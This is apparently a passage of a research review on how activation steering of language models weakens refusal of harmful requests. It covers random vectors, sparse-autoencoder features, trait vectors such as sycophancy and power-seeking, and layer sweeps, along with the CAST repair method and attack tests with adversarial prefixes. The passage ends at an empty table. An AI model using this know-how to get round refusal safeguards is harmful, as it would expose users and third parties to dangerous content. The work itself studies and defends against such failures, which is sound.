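Even so, Llama lost less than 1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. That is weak evidence that the model was otherwise intact. *How Far Can You Steer?* found that steering settings chosen to reduce scores by at most three points on MMLU and two similar tests still lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by an average of 10.2 points.

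### Random vectors

The test used 100 harmful requests from ten categories, and the unsteered models refused every request. The researchers tried 1,000 random vectors on each of three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon3 7B). A language model judged the answers and counted incoherent or repetitive ones as safe. People checked 100 of Llama's answers that the judge had marked harmful and disagreed with the judge on six.

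On average, Llama gave a harmful answer 4.6% of the time and Qwen 3.8%. The harm came from many vectors rather than a few unusual ones. Of the 1,000 vectors, 387 made Llama answer at least five of the harmful requests, and 313 made Qwen do so.

The first version of the paper, from September 2025, reports a range of 2 to 27% across models, and the revision reports 1 to 13%. Much of the difference probably comes from the steering strength, c. The first version reported 17% for the older Llama 3 8B at c = 2 and 10% for Qwen at c = 1.5. The results below are from the revision unless the first version is named.

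The models refused every request at the start, so compliance could only rise, even if the disturbance strengthened refusal as often as it weakened it. *How Far Can You Steer?* used random vectors as a control and found that they changed the targeted behaviors by less than half a percentage point on average in each of four models. Random vectors may therefore cause scattered failures, which still produce harmful answers, without shifting a model toward harmful behavior overall.

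Adding a random vector to an activation could weaken refusal by making the activation longer. Each transformer block rescales the residual stream to a standard length before processing it. If the vector makes an activation 1.25 times as long and adds nothing along the refusal direction, rescaling shrinks the refusal signal to 80% of its former size. This loss is nearly the same for every random vector, but Korznikov and colleagues found that different vectors made the model comply with different harmful requests. The rest of the effect must therefore depend on how later layers respond to each vector.

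### Features with harmless labels

Developers who steer a model usually want a direction with a known meaning, and a common source is a sparse autoencoder. This is a small separate network trained to rebuild the activations at one layer from a few active parts:

z = TopK(Wₑᵀx), x̂ = W_d z

Here x is an activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. The vector z has many more entries than x, but TopK sets all except the k largest to zero. Each entry of z, called a feature, is ideally active only on text about one thing, such as Python code. People or language models label the feature by reading that text. The matching column of W_d is the feature's direction, which steering adds to the activations.

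Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 features from an autoencoder that the company Goodfire trained on layer 19. The text of the revised paper reports that 353 of them each led to harmful answers to at least five requests, but a figure caption gives 668. The first version has 668 in both places, so the caption probably wasn't updated.

If the count of 353 is right, features did about as much damage as random vectors, 387 of which reached the same mark. The comparison is rough because the random vectors were added at layer 16. The first version reports that features were two to four percentage points more harmful than random vectors under identical conditions, but that result comes from a single request. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) argues that researchers need to compare sparse features with other directions at matched strength before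 calling their effects cleaner.

Some of the features that led to harmful answers have harmless labels, such as modal verbs, lists and Portuguese. These labels are a poor guide to safety because they describe the text that activates a feature, not the effect of adding its direction to the activations. Steering also strengthens the feature on every token, whereas ordinary text activates it on only some. A feature may also affect how an answer begins, and refusal depends heavily on the opening words. For example, "cannot" is a modal verb, and steering toward lists could make an answer start with a numbered step instead of an apology. These links are conjectures, and the results with random vectors suggest that steering can weaken refusal without them.

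Feature directions also overlap, because an autoencoder has many more features than the activation has dimensions and their directions cannot all be perpendicular. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 10 units of one also adds 3 units along the other. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found signs of this in features related to refusal. In the middle of Gemma-2-9B, features with closer neighbors needed less strength to raise the refusal rate by ten percentage points, with a rank correlation of −0.55. They did not measure side effects, but steering one feature could unintentionally change others that overlap with it.

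The 30 most harmful features had close to zero overlap with the refusal direction. However, Li and colleagues find that overlap with that direction helps predict the harm from vectors built for personality traits.

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used requests that the models did not always refuse, so the refusal rate could move either way. When they steered Qwen3-4B with a randomly chosen feature, its refusal rate on the unsafe requests in a mixed set of prompts fell from 76% to 1.2%. This probably overstates the harm, because they counted refusals only by stock phrases, and gibberish would have counted as a failure to refuse. On another test set, steering with a feature chosen to increase refusal raised refusals of unsafe requests from 68.5% to 95.0%, but also raised refusals of safe ones from 3.2% to 51.6%.

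Harmful answers can also look cautious. When Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama with a feature labeled "brand identity" through Goodfire's public interface, at its default settings, the model sometimes opened with a note that its answer was hypothetical or educational before giving the harmful content.

A vector that caused a harmful answer to one request seldom did so for others. If it caused one in one category, its chance of causing one on a random request from another category was rarely above that category's average. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that comprehensive screening for dangerous features is practically infeasible. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict which requests will get harmful answers, but a developer can still estimate how often a particular vector causes them. A vector that causes harmful answers to 5% of requests would cause none in a test of 10 requests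 about 60% of the time, but would cause none in a test of 60 requests only about 5% of the time.

### The layer sweep

Korznikov and colleagues steered a Llama model with 1,000 random vectors at different depths and counted harmful answers. The rate was highest when they steered early and middle layers, peaked at layer 16 of 32, and dropped sharply in late layers. They scaled the vectors in proportion to the length of each layer's activations, so differences in that length cannot explain the pattern.

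However, the sweep used only one harmful request. Testing a thousand vectors gives a precise rate for that request, but other requests could have a different profile, since vectors that work on one request often fail on another.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, ran a broader test with 100 harmful requests and 12 models, perturbing each layer in turn. They scaled each random vector to the same mean and spread as the activation it was added to, which makes the two equally long (c = 1). They added the vector at each step of generating the answer.

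For six of the models, the table shows the layer where perturbation most often produced harmful answers. The underlying rates come only from cases where a perturbation had already succeeded, so they show where the models are vulnerable but not how often the models fail.

| Model | Number of layers | Peak in the safety-trained version | Peak in the base version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 9 | 17 |
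| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 14 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 17 | 23 |

The safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B is most vulnerable at layer 17, next to the peak Korznikov and colleagues found. In all three families, the safety-trained version is most vulnerable at an earlier layer than the base version. One explanation is that safety training builds refusal in the early and middle layers, so disturbing those layers damages it most. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) also places refusal in the middle of the network, and in its MLP blocks. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering in the earlier layers made harmful answers more likely in both models it tested.

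The two studies agree much less about how often refusals fail. Gu and colleagues found that, at the most vulnerable layer, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 41% of requests and Qwen2.5-7B to 45%, about ten times the averages in *The Rogue Scalpel*. Their push was stronger, and they picked the worst layer after seeing the results. Their judge was also less reliable, agreeing with human labels on 79% of a sample. Llama's rate at its worst layer also varied with the random vector, from 42% to 65% across three seeds.

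Gu and colleagues also report that 96% of requests to Llama produced a harmful answer at at least one layer. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because each request had 32 chances to produce one. If each chance were independent and had only a 5% probability of producing a harmful answer, 81% of requests would still produce at least one.

Whichever layer they perturbed, the model's predictions moved further from the originals with each token, and longer answers were more often harmful. Steering at every token is therefore riskier than steering once, which supports the suspicion that HeadEdit did well against other methods partly because it acts on only one token.

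### Safer, or only weaker?

Steering at late layers may cause fewer harmful answers only because it has less effect overall. The layer sweep cannot show whether this is true, because random vectors have no intended effect to compare with the harm.

*How Far Can You Steer?* found that the intended effects of steering peaked near the middle of the Llama and Mistral models and later in Qwen2.5. It also measured side effects by steering each of seven behaviors in turn and recording the change in the other six, with each added vector scaled to 20% of the average activation length. The average change was about 3.6 percentage points at 42% of the model's depth, and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at six other depths from 25% to 75%. In the Llama and Mistral models, steering worked best in about the same region where side effects were largest across all four models, so adding the vector later would reduce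 both the intended effects and the side effects.

Khan and colleagues found that steering later in the model can also require more strength. They looked for the smallest strength at which each feature raised the refusal rate by ten points. In Gemma-2-9B, only 3% of features failed to reach that threshold at any strength tried when steering at 48% of the model's depth, compared with 46% of features at 86% of the depth. The difference was much smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where every feature succeeded at both 47% and 72% of the depth, and the average strength needed rose only from 6.1 to 6.7. They did not scale strength to the length of the activations, which changes with depth, so part of the difference in Gemma may be because the later push was smaller relative to the activations.

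The judge's rules could also explain some of the drop in harmful answers in late layers, because Korznikov and colleagues count incoherent answers as safe. A random vector added just before the output acts much like a fixed bonus or penalty on each token in the vocabulary. If it is strong enough to change the answer, it will probably produce wrong words. A low rate of harmful answers could therefore mean that the model still refuses or that it has stopped making sense.

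Steering late layers can also weaken refusal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* found that a vector aimed against refusal still worked near the end of a Qwen model. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* found that steering very early layers had more erratic effects than steering middle or late layers.

On this evidence, steering at later layers is clearly weaker, but nobody has shown that it is safer for the same benefit. A developer who moves a vector to a later layer and strengthens it to restore the intended effect might also restore the harm. To find out, researchers would need to adjust a useful vector's strength at each layer until the benefit is the same, then count harmful and incoherent answers separately.

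### Training against disturbances

The weakness in the middle layers comes partly from how developers train models. Gu and colleagues trained models for 20 steps to give their original answers while random perturbations disturbed the vulnerable layers. They then averaged the new weights with the old ones to limit loss of ability. Around the most vulnerable layer, the rate of harmful answers fell from 57% to 22% in the safety-trained Llama-3.2-3B and from 29% to 9% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 35% to 28% in Llama-3.1-8B.

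Accuracy on tests of mathematics and common sense fell by at most four points in these three models. The tests did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the training may also have made the models refuse too much without the tests detecting it. The training also shifted Qwen's most vulnerable layer from 14 to 19, so a developer who had chosen a steering layer for its safety would need to test it again afterwards.

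## Trait vectors, their overlap with refusal, and a repair

Random vectors and sparse features weaken refusal erratically, each on a different, scattered set of requests. Vectors built to bring out a trait have more regular effects. In an audit of six models, Li and colleagues found that these vectors can raise or lower a model's attack success rate by tens of percentage points, and that the angle between a vector and the refusal direction largely predicts whether the rate rises or falls. In August 2026, two members of the team, Li and Kasneci, published a method for repairing the vectors.

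### Nine traits on six models

The audit used contrastive activation addition, with n multiple-choice questions for each trait:

v = (1/n) Σ [h(p, y⁺) − h(p, y⁻)]

Here p is a question, y⁺ is the answer letter that shows the trait, y⁻ is the opposite letter, and h is the activation at that letter. Most of the question's contribution cancels out, but the remainder can include more than the trait. If the answer that shows the trait also tends to be more agreeable, the vector will contain some agreeableness.

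Li and colleagues built vectors for nine traits: self-awareness (here, confidence in being a capable text model), sycophancy, openness, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), hallucination, a survival instinct, a preference for immediate rewards, willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, and opposition to LGBTQ rights. None of these traits directly concerns refusal. They used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion weights. They steered each model at a layer between 44% and 75% of the way through, where steering strongly affected behavior on harmless prompts. They varied the multiplier m from −1.5 to 1.5.

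At every setting, the models received 100 harmful requests in plain form and again under each of two simple, fixed rewordings, A and B. Steering usually had a modest effect on plain requests, but on reworded ones, steering with some trait vectors often raised the attack success rate by more than 30 points. The largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50. Reversing the sign of m roughly reversed the effect, so a vector that weakened refusal when added tended to strengthen it when subtracted.

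A trait's name is a poor guide to how steering toward it affects attack success. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally raised attack success, plausibly because both make a model more compliant. Steering toward coordination with other AI systems lowered it, even though that trait sounds dangerous. Steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights also lowered it, but that vector is designed to push a model toward prejudice, and it made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. Measuring only attack success would miss both problems and make the steered model appear safer.

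The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. In the audit, steering toward self-awareness raised Qwen 14B's rate on plain requests by 38 points. Li and Kasneci's later study steered toward the same trait at the same layer, but the rate rose by only 8.1 points, even at m = 1.5. The audit used a general-purpose language model as its judge, while the later study used StrongREJECT, a grader built for harmful answers. This difference probably explains some of the gap.

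Li and colleagues argue that general damage cannot explain the lost refusals because steering left the models' general ability intact, but their evidence is mixed. Llama lost up to 8.5 points on MMLU. Gemma scored 22% with or without steering, below the 25% expected from guessing, so its score could hardly have shown any damage.

### What the angle predicts

To find a better predictor than the trait's name, the researchers computed each vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction r. They summarized the vector's effect on safety as

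s(v) = [ASR(m = 1.5) − ASR(m = −1.5)] / 3

where ASR is the attack success rate, so s is the change in percentage points per unit of m. For each model they then fitted a straight line through nine points, one per trait:

s(v) = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r)

A negative γ₁ means that vectors pointing away from the refusal direction raise attack success. The table gives γ₁ with R², the share of the variation in s that the line accounts for, in brackets.

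| Model | Plain requests | Rewording A | Rewording B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | −22 (0.66) | 1.5 (0.02) | −32 (0.88) |
| Llama 7B | −18 (0.90) | −37 (0.87) | −54 (0.94) |
| Gemma 7B | −52 (0.85) | −82 (0.87) | −39 (0.64) |
| Qwen 7B | −27 (0.92) | −125 (0.85) | −66 (0.88) |
| Qwen 14B | −20 (0.61) | −181 (0.91) | −154 (0.98) |
| Qwen 32B | −29 (0.84) | −193 (0.88) | −242 (0.91) |

The main analysis used rewording A, where R² was between 0.85 and 0.91 in five models and 0.02 in Qwen 3B. With that rewording, steering changed Qwen 3B's attack success by only 1.4 percentage points on average, so there was almost no change to predict. Qwen 3B fits the pattern on plain requests and with rewording B.

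Small overlaps with the refusal direction have large effects on attack success. In Qwen 32B, lowering a vector's similarity to that direction by 0.1 adds about 19 points of attack success per unit of m. Since s cannot exceed 33 points in either direction, the fitted line can span a similarity range only about 0.35 wide. If that range is centered near zero, any vector's component along the refusal direction accounts for at most about 3% of its squared length.

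The high R² values need some caution because they come from only nine points. The strongest correlation with rewording A, −0.95, has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.77 to −0.99. The similarities also fall into two groups, with some traits aligned with refusal and others opposed to it. A line through two well-separated groups can fit well even if similarity predicts little within each group.

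Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap, since γ₁ becomes steeper as the Qwen models grow. This happens with both rewordings, but on plain requests γ₁ stays between −20 and −29. Differences in vector length could also explain the trend, because cosine similarity ignores length and a longer vector at the same angle pushes further along the refusal direction. Li and Kasneci later used a smaller multiplier to train their repair on Qwen 14B because its activations are larger at the steering layer. Repeating the regression with the length of the refusal component, relative to the typical activation, would show how much of the trend remains.

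### Removing the refusal component

A correlation cannot show that the overlap causes the change, so the researchers removed it. They subtracted from each vector the part that lies along r, taken as a vector of length 1, and steered with what was left:

v⊥ = v − (rᵀv) r

They then compared the average size of the change in attack success with and without the refusal component, counting rises and falls alike. In Qwen 14B with rewording A, removing the component shrank the average change from 20.6 to 17.4 points. Averaged over the three forms of request, the reduction was 25% in Llama, 15% in Gemma, between 19 and 20% in the three larger Qwen models, and 11% in Qwen 3B. The refusal component therefore causes more of the change than its small share of the vector would suggest, but most of the change remains without it.

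This is compatible with an R² near 0.9. If vectors opposed to r also tend to oppose other directions that support refusal, the angle to r would predict the whole effect, even though the component along r produces only part of it.

Li and colleagues offer two explanations for the remainder. One is that refusal has other directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, and a vector perpendicular to r can still overlap with them. The other is that later layers rebuild the missing component. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first of which is for refusal, and a later layer subtracts half of the second from the first. Adding a steering vector of (0, 4) doesn't change the refusal number directly, but after that layer the refusal number is 2 lower than it would have been without steering.

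The best place to steer depends on which explanation is right. If later layers rebuild the component along r, a vector added near the output would disturb refusal less, because fewer layers follow it. If there are extra refusal directions, steering could disturb refusal at any depth where they exist. Researchers could test this by steering with v⊥ while holding the component along r fixed at every later layer. If the disturbance disappeared, rebuilding would be the main cause. The audit did not include this experiment.

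### Harm without overlap

Korznikov and colleagues' results on sparse features seem to contradict the audit. They took the 30 features that most often led Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful answers and computed each one's similarity to the refusal direction. The average was 0.027, with a spread of 0.021. The most harmful feature, which led to harmful answers to 35 of 100 requests, had a similarity of 0.005. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a similarity about 0.016 above or below zero, so these values are close to chance. Korznikov and colleagues reject alignment with the refusal direction as the main mechanism and suggest that steering interferes with nonlinear parts of the model.

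Part of the conflict comes from the choice of vectors. A list of the most harmful features can show that a vector can do harm without overlapping with r, but ruling out any effect of overlap would require a comparison with harmless features and with features that strengthen refusal. Their test also could not detect stronger refusal. The audit could, because its traits lay on both sides of the refusal direction and its reworded requests left room for attack success to fall.

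The size of the added vector may matter too. Korznikov and colleagues added vectors three quarters as long as the average activation. At a similarity of 0.027 to r, such a vector moves the activation along r by only 2% of the activation's length, so nearly all of the harm must come from the vector's components in other directions. When the added vector is small, the model's response is roughly proportional to it, and the response to a few fixed directions can predict most of the outcome. A large vector can move later layers into states where that approximation fails.

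The effect of steering on refusal may also depend on the model. Li and Kasneci tested trait vectors on Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the near-zero similarities, and found that steering in either direction could weaken its refusals. In one test, the attack success rate averaged over three traits rose by 29.9 points at m = 1.5 and by 23.6 points at m = −1.5. Movement along a single refusal direction cannot easily explain this, because adding and subtracting the same vector should have opposite effects. In the two Qwen models they tested, mostly positive steering weakened refusals, as the overlap account predicts.

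The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because most of the disturbance in the audit also remained after the refusal component was removed. Most likely, overlap with r raises or lowers refusal across many requests, while other interactions determine which particular requests fail. A developer can therefore treat a vector that points away from r as a warning, but a lack of overlap does not show that a vector is safe. A direct test would compute the similarity for all 1,000 features, steer with each at several strengths, and use requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

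### Learning which direction to remove

If the standard refusal direction accounts for only part of the damage, there might be a better direction to remove. Li and Kasneci search for one for each steering vector. They call their method constrained ablation for safe steering (CAST). Conditional activation steering, a different method, has the same acronym.

Let u be the learned direction, with length 1. The repair removes the part of v along u and restores the original length:

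ṽ = v − (uᵀv) u

v\* = ṽ × ‖v‖ / ‖ṽ‖

For example, if v = (3, −4) and u = (0, 1), the component of v along u is −4, and removing it leaves (3, 0). Rescaling that to v's original length of 5 gives the repaired vector, (5, 0).

The search looks for the u that solves

minimize L_safety(u), subject to L_effect(u) ≤ ε_e and L_false(u) ≤ ε_f

L_safety measures lost refusals on harmful requests, L_effect measures how far the repaired vector departs from the original one's intended effect, and L_false measures added refusals on harmless requests. The two tolerances ε set the limits. Gradient descent needs a smooth measure of refusal, so the method compares the probabilities that two versions of the model give to a short list R of words common in refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry":

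D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)], summed over the words s in R

For L_safety, p comes from the unsteered model and q from the model with the repaired vector. If p gives "cannot" a probability of 0.8 and q gives it 0.4, that word adds 0.55 to the loss. If q gives it 0.9, the word subtracts 0.09. The search therefore favors vectors that make the model refuse harmful requests more firmly than it did without steering.

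L_false penalizes added refusals on harmless requests, using the same word list with the two models in the opposite order. L_effect compares the full output distributions under the repaired and original steering over 16 tokens, on prompts about the trait. The two refusal losses cover only the first four tokens, a shortcut that relies on refusals appearing early.

Choosing fixed weights for the three losses would require tuning by hand for each vector. Li and Kasneci instead let the weights adjust during training, using a primal-dual method. They combine the losses as

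L = L_safety + λ_e (L_effect − ε_e) + λ_f (L_false − ε_f)

and alternate two updates. The primal update moves u a small step in the direction that lowers L, then resets its length to 1. The dual update changes the weights:

λ_e ← max(0, λ_e + η (L_effect − ε_e))

λ_f ← max(0, λ_f + η (L_false − ε_f))

When the repair breaks a limit, the matching weight grows, so the next steps do more to satisfy that limit. The weight shrinks when the repair is well within the limit, which leaves more room to improve safety. For Qwen 7B, ε_e was 0.003, η was 0.25, and λ_e started at 0.4. If L_effect were 0.043, one update would raise λ_e to 0.41. The problem is not guaranteed to have a single best solution, and the method satisfies the limits only approximately.

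Training used 1,844 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, and 800 or 900 prompts about each trait. It took about 90 minutes on one GPU for the smaller models and changed none of their weights.

### What the repair achieved

The main tests covered three traits (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) on three models. The harmful requests came in seven forms: plain, reworded in three ways included in training, and reworded in three ways not included in training. The table shows the attack success rate in percent at m = 1, averaged over traits and forms.

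| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Standard refusal direction removed | CAST repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The repair brought both Qwen models below their unsteered rates and Llama to within a point of its unsteered rate. Removing the standard refusal direction undid 45% of the increase in Qwen 14B but only about 15% in the other two models. An update's side effects depend on more than where it acts. The original and repaired vectors act at the same layer and have the same length, so neither depth nor strength can explain the difference between 35.0% and 15.7%.

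Li and Kasneci report that, averaged over the three traits, the repaired vectors never raised attack success by more than 4.6 points over the unsteered model, at any strength or for any form of request. A single vector can do more damage than this average, which matters to a developer who deploys only one. On Llama at m = 1.5, the repaired corrigibility vector raised attack success by 12.5 points in one test and by 7.1 points on plain requests. These increases are far smaller than the original vector's, which were 47.2 and 43.7 points in the same two tests.

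A language model scored open-ended answers for the trait on a scale from 0 to 10 to test whether steering still worked. On average, the repaired vectors produced 104.9% of the original shift in Qwen 7B, 112.6% in Llama 8B and 87.6% in Qwen 14B. With positive steering in Qwen 14B, they produced only about 75%.

Li and Kasneci take the values above 100% as a sign that the harmful component partly competes with the trait, but the rescaling step could produce the same result. After removing part of a vector, the method stretches what remains, which strengthens the remainder's effect. If the removed part had a similarity of 0.46 with the original vector and contributed nothing to the trait, stretching alone would raise the effect by about 12.6%, assuming the effect grows in proportion to length.

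The repaired vectors raised false refusals by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered models on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In some cases the repair reduced an accidental benefit of the original vector. Steering Llama toward corrigibility had lowered false refusals by 5.6 points, but after the repair they were only 1.8 points below the unsteered level. On four tests of general ability, most scores stayed within a few points of those with the original vector. The largest loss was 5.2 points, on a test of instruction following.

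The limits in the objective were essential. Li and Kasneci removed them in turn for the corrigibility vector on Llama. The table gives changes from the unsteered model at m = 1, in percentage points except for the trait score.

| Version | Attack success | Trait score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
| Full repair | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
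| No limit on lost effect | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither limit | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Without either limit, false refusals rose by 50 points, and the trait score fell because the model refused most of the questions meant to measure the trait. Attack success was only 2.3 points lower than with the full repair.

Developers get finer control by adjusting the tolerance for lost effect. For power-seeking in Qwen 14B, a tolerance of 0.001 kept 93% of the intended shift and left attack success 2.7 points below the unsteered model. Raising the tolerance to 0.01 lowered attack success by another 1.3 points but kept only 40% of the shift.

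### Is the harmful part separable?

The ICML conference lists the work as *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*. The results strongly support "reducible". "Separable" is the claim that a steering vector contains one part that brings out the trait and another that damages safety, and that the repair deletes the damaging part.

However, the repair can do more than delete part of a vector. Because it restores the vector's length, removing the right direction can produce any new vector of the same length less than 90 degrees from the old one. Suppose v = (5, 0), where the second number represents refusal. Removing the direction (0.6, −0.8) leaves (3.2, 2.4), which rescales to (4, 3). The repaired vector now strengthens refusal, which the original did not affect.

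Something like this probably happened in the experiments. The objective rewards extra refusal, and both Qwen models ended up refusing more reworded harmful requests than before steering. The clearest case is the version without limits, where the search turned a vector that slightly reduced false refusals into one that raised them by 50 points. The experiments therefore show that there is a vector close to the original that has nearly the same effect on the trait but weakens safety much less. That is what a developer needs, but it does not establish that the original vector had a distinct harmful part.

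Li and Kasneci also tested whether the damage spans more than one dimension, by removing up to eight learned directions at once. They used the power-seeking vector on Qwen 7B at m = 1. The table again shows changes from the unsteered model.

| Directions removed | Attack success | Trait score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.9 | +1.10 | +0.2 |
| 1 | −6.8 | +1.11 | +0.4 |
| 2 | −8.7 | +0.49 | +1.0 |
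| 4 | −6.8 | +0.96 | +0.6 |
| 8 | −6.0 | +0.95 | +0.4 |

They conclude that one direction gives the best balance. That is a sensible practical choice, but we can't tell from the comparison how many dimensions the damage has, because removing several directions from a single vector always gives the same result as removing one well-chosen direction. For example, removing the second and third axes from (2, 3, 4) leaves (2, 0, 0), and so does removing the single direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). All four versions could in principle have reached the same repaired vector, so the differences between them must come from the training process. The drop in the trait score from 1.11 to 0.49 suggests that results may vary considerably between training runs.

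The similarities between the directions that the method learned for different traits are better evidence of a shared cause. Within each model, they ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, far above chance. Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions for Qwen 7B and removed the average from a sycophancy vector not used in training. This reduced the vector's effect on attack success from +10.6 to +4.7 points, while a repair trained on that vector reduced it to −5.5. Some of the damage therefore follows a common pattern, but reusing one direction for every vector loses some of the benefit.

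The choice of traits limits how far these results generalize. Li and Kasneci picked corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness because those were the easiest to steer, so they could measure whether the effect survived the repair. Many traits respond weakly to steering. The sycophancy vector, one of three extra vectors they tested only on Qwen 7B, moved the trait score by less than 0.05 on the ten-point scale but still raised attack success by 10.6 points. Such a vector has almost no benefit to preserve, so the simplest repair is not to use it.

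The other two extra vectors were for immediate rewards and concise answers. The repair worked on both, and conciseness has no obvious link to refusal. Traits that consist partly of complying or refusing are harder cases. Repairing a vector meant to make a model more accommodating might remove its intended effect along with the harm to safety, because the safety objective would conflict with the limit on how much of that effect can be lost. The results for the main traits don't show whether this happens.

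The experiments also don't test whether steering changes a model's other values. They measure harmful answers and false refusals, and they treat expressing the trait as the goal. A power-seeking vector would therefore count as a success if the model still refused harmful requests and expressed as much desire for power as it did before the repair.

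## Vectors for fewer refusals and for JSON output, tested under attack

Developers are less likely to steer a product toward power-seeking than toward refusing fewer harmless requests, keeping to a document the user supplies, or writing output that other software can read. Two studies published in 2026 built steering vectors for such purposes and tested the steered models under attack. The attackers could write prompts but could not see or change the vectors.

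### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call steering specific when it changes the target behavior and nothing else. They divide specificity into three kinds:

- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its ability on unrelated tasks.
- Control specificity means that the model keeps a related behavior that steering could easily disturb. If the aim is fewer refusals of harmless requests, the related behavior is refusing harmful ones.
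- Robust specificity means that the related behavior also survives a change in the input, such as an adversarial prefix added to a harmful request.

For each kind of specificity, they subtract the original model's score from the steered model's, so a negative result means steering lowered the score. Of the 12 earlier steering papers they reviewed, two had at least partly tested control specificity, and none had tested robust specificity.

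The researchers compared five ways of finding a direction from 256 training examples:

- Difference in means is the averaging method behind contrastive activation addition.
- A linear probe is a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart, and its weights serve as the vector.
- A supervised steering vector comes from gradient descent, which adjusts it to make the good answers more likely.
- Rank-one representation fine-tuning combines the classifier's objective with that of making good answers more likely.
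- Partial orthogonalization starts from the difference between harmless requests that sound harmful and ordinary ones. It subtracts some of that direction's overlap with true refusal, then erases what remains from the activations.

The good examples were helpful answers to harmless requests, and the bad ones were refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful. To protect safety, the researchers also included refusals of harmful requests among the good examples. Partial orthogonalization has its own safeguard in the subtraction step. The researchers tuned the strength so that the model would answer as many harmless requests and as few harmful ones as possible.

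The tests covered four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B. The attack test combined 100 harmful requests with 25 adversarial prefixes from a public collection, for a total of 2,500 prompts. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, scored the answers. The table gives each original model's percentage, followed by the range of changes in percentage points across the five methods.

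| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe answers, plain harmful requests | Safe answers, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84 (+4 to +10) | 97 (−10 to +1) | 55 (−30 to −19) |
| Qwen 7B | 84 (+4 to +10) | 88 (−3 to +5) | 60 (−18 to −5) |
| Llama 3B | 68 (+16 to +32) | 95 (−8 to +1) | 92 (−15 to −8) |
| Gemma 2B | 63 (+9 to +18) | 92 (+4 for all) | 60 (−16 to −10) |

General specificity mostly held. The one clear exception was the supervised vector on Qwen, which lowered the MMLU score by 29 points. Control specificity also mostly held, though it fell by 10 points with the linear probe on Llama 8B and by 7 or 8 points with three methods on Llama 3B. Under attack, safety fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. It fell least, by 5 points, with the supervised vector on Qwen, but that vector had also damaged the model's general ability and made it only slightly more helpful.

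Partial orthogonalization is the most informative case because it is designed to avoid the true refusal direction. Safety changed by −3 to +5 points on plain requests but fell by 9 to 25 points under attack. This is consistent with the audit of trait vectors, where most of the disturbance remained after researchers removed the refusal component.

Goyal and Daumé observe that the most useful vectors often do the most damage. This is nearly true within Llama 8B, where the linear probe had both the largest gain on the test in the table and the largest loss. But Llama 3B gained far more than Llama 8B and lost less, so the trade-off depends heavily on the model.

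Including refusals of harmful requests in the training data gave little protection for difference in means, the linear probe and rank-one fine-tuning. Leaving them out changed the loss under attack by at most six points in either direction. The refusals helped the supervised vector more, reducing its loss on Llama 8B from 32 points to 19. But they also reduced the vector's improvement in answering harmless requests from 10 points to 4, so much of the added safety may come from the vector being weaker.

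### Faithfulness to a source

The same pattern appeared in a task unrelated to harm: making a model follow a supplied text even when the text contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, the model has to say who won the 1994 US college basketball championship, given a text that names the wrong team.

Steering raised the share of answers that matched the supplied text by 8 to 27 percentage points. When the models received no text, their accuracy changed by −7 to +5 points. But when the text was irrelevant, such as a sentence about the 1996 champion, accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points. Qwen's accuracy on these questions fell from 25% to between 1% and 8%.

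The steered models evidently relied on any supplied text, even when it didn't answer the question. This may be because every text in the training data was relevant. Robust specificity can therefore fail without an attacker, for example when a search system retrieves the wrong document.

### A compliance vector and a JSON vector

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built a compliance vector to reduce refusals and another vector to produce JSON. For the compliance vector, they paired each of 100 harmless instructions with a refusal opening and a compliant one. They found the main direction that separates the two kinds of opening, pointed it toward compliance, and added it at nine layers between 15 and 24.

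For the JSON vector they used 400 questions, each with and without a request for JSON. The average difference in activations, scaled to length 1, gives a direction u. The edit, at a single layer, is

h′ = h + (z̄ − uᵀh) u

where z̄ is the average value of uᵀh on prompts that ask for JSON. This sets the activation's component along u to a fixed value. If z̄ is 5 and a prompt's own component is 2, the edit adds 3 units, while a prompt already at 5 gets no change.

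Both vectors did their job. The table gives percentages before and after steering, on 100 test prompts for each task.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, compliance vector | Valid JSON, JSON vector |
|---|---|---|
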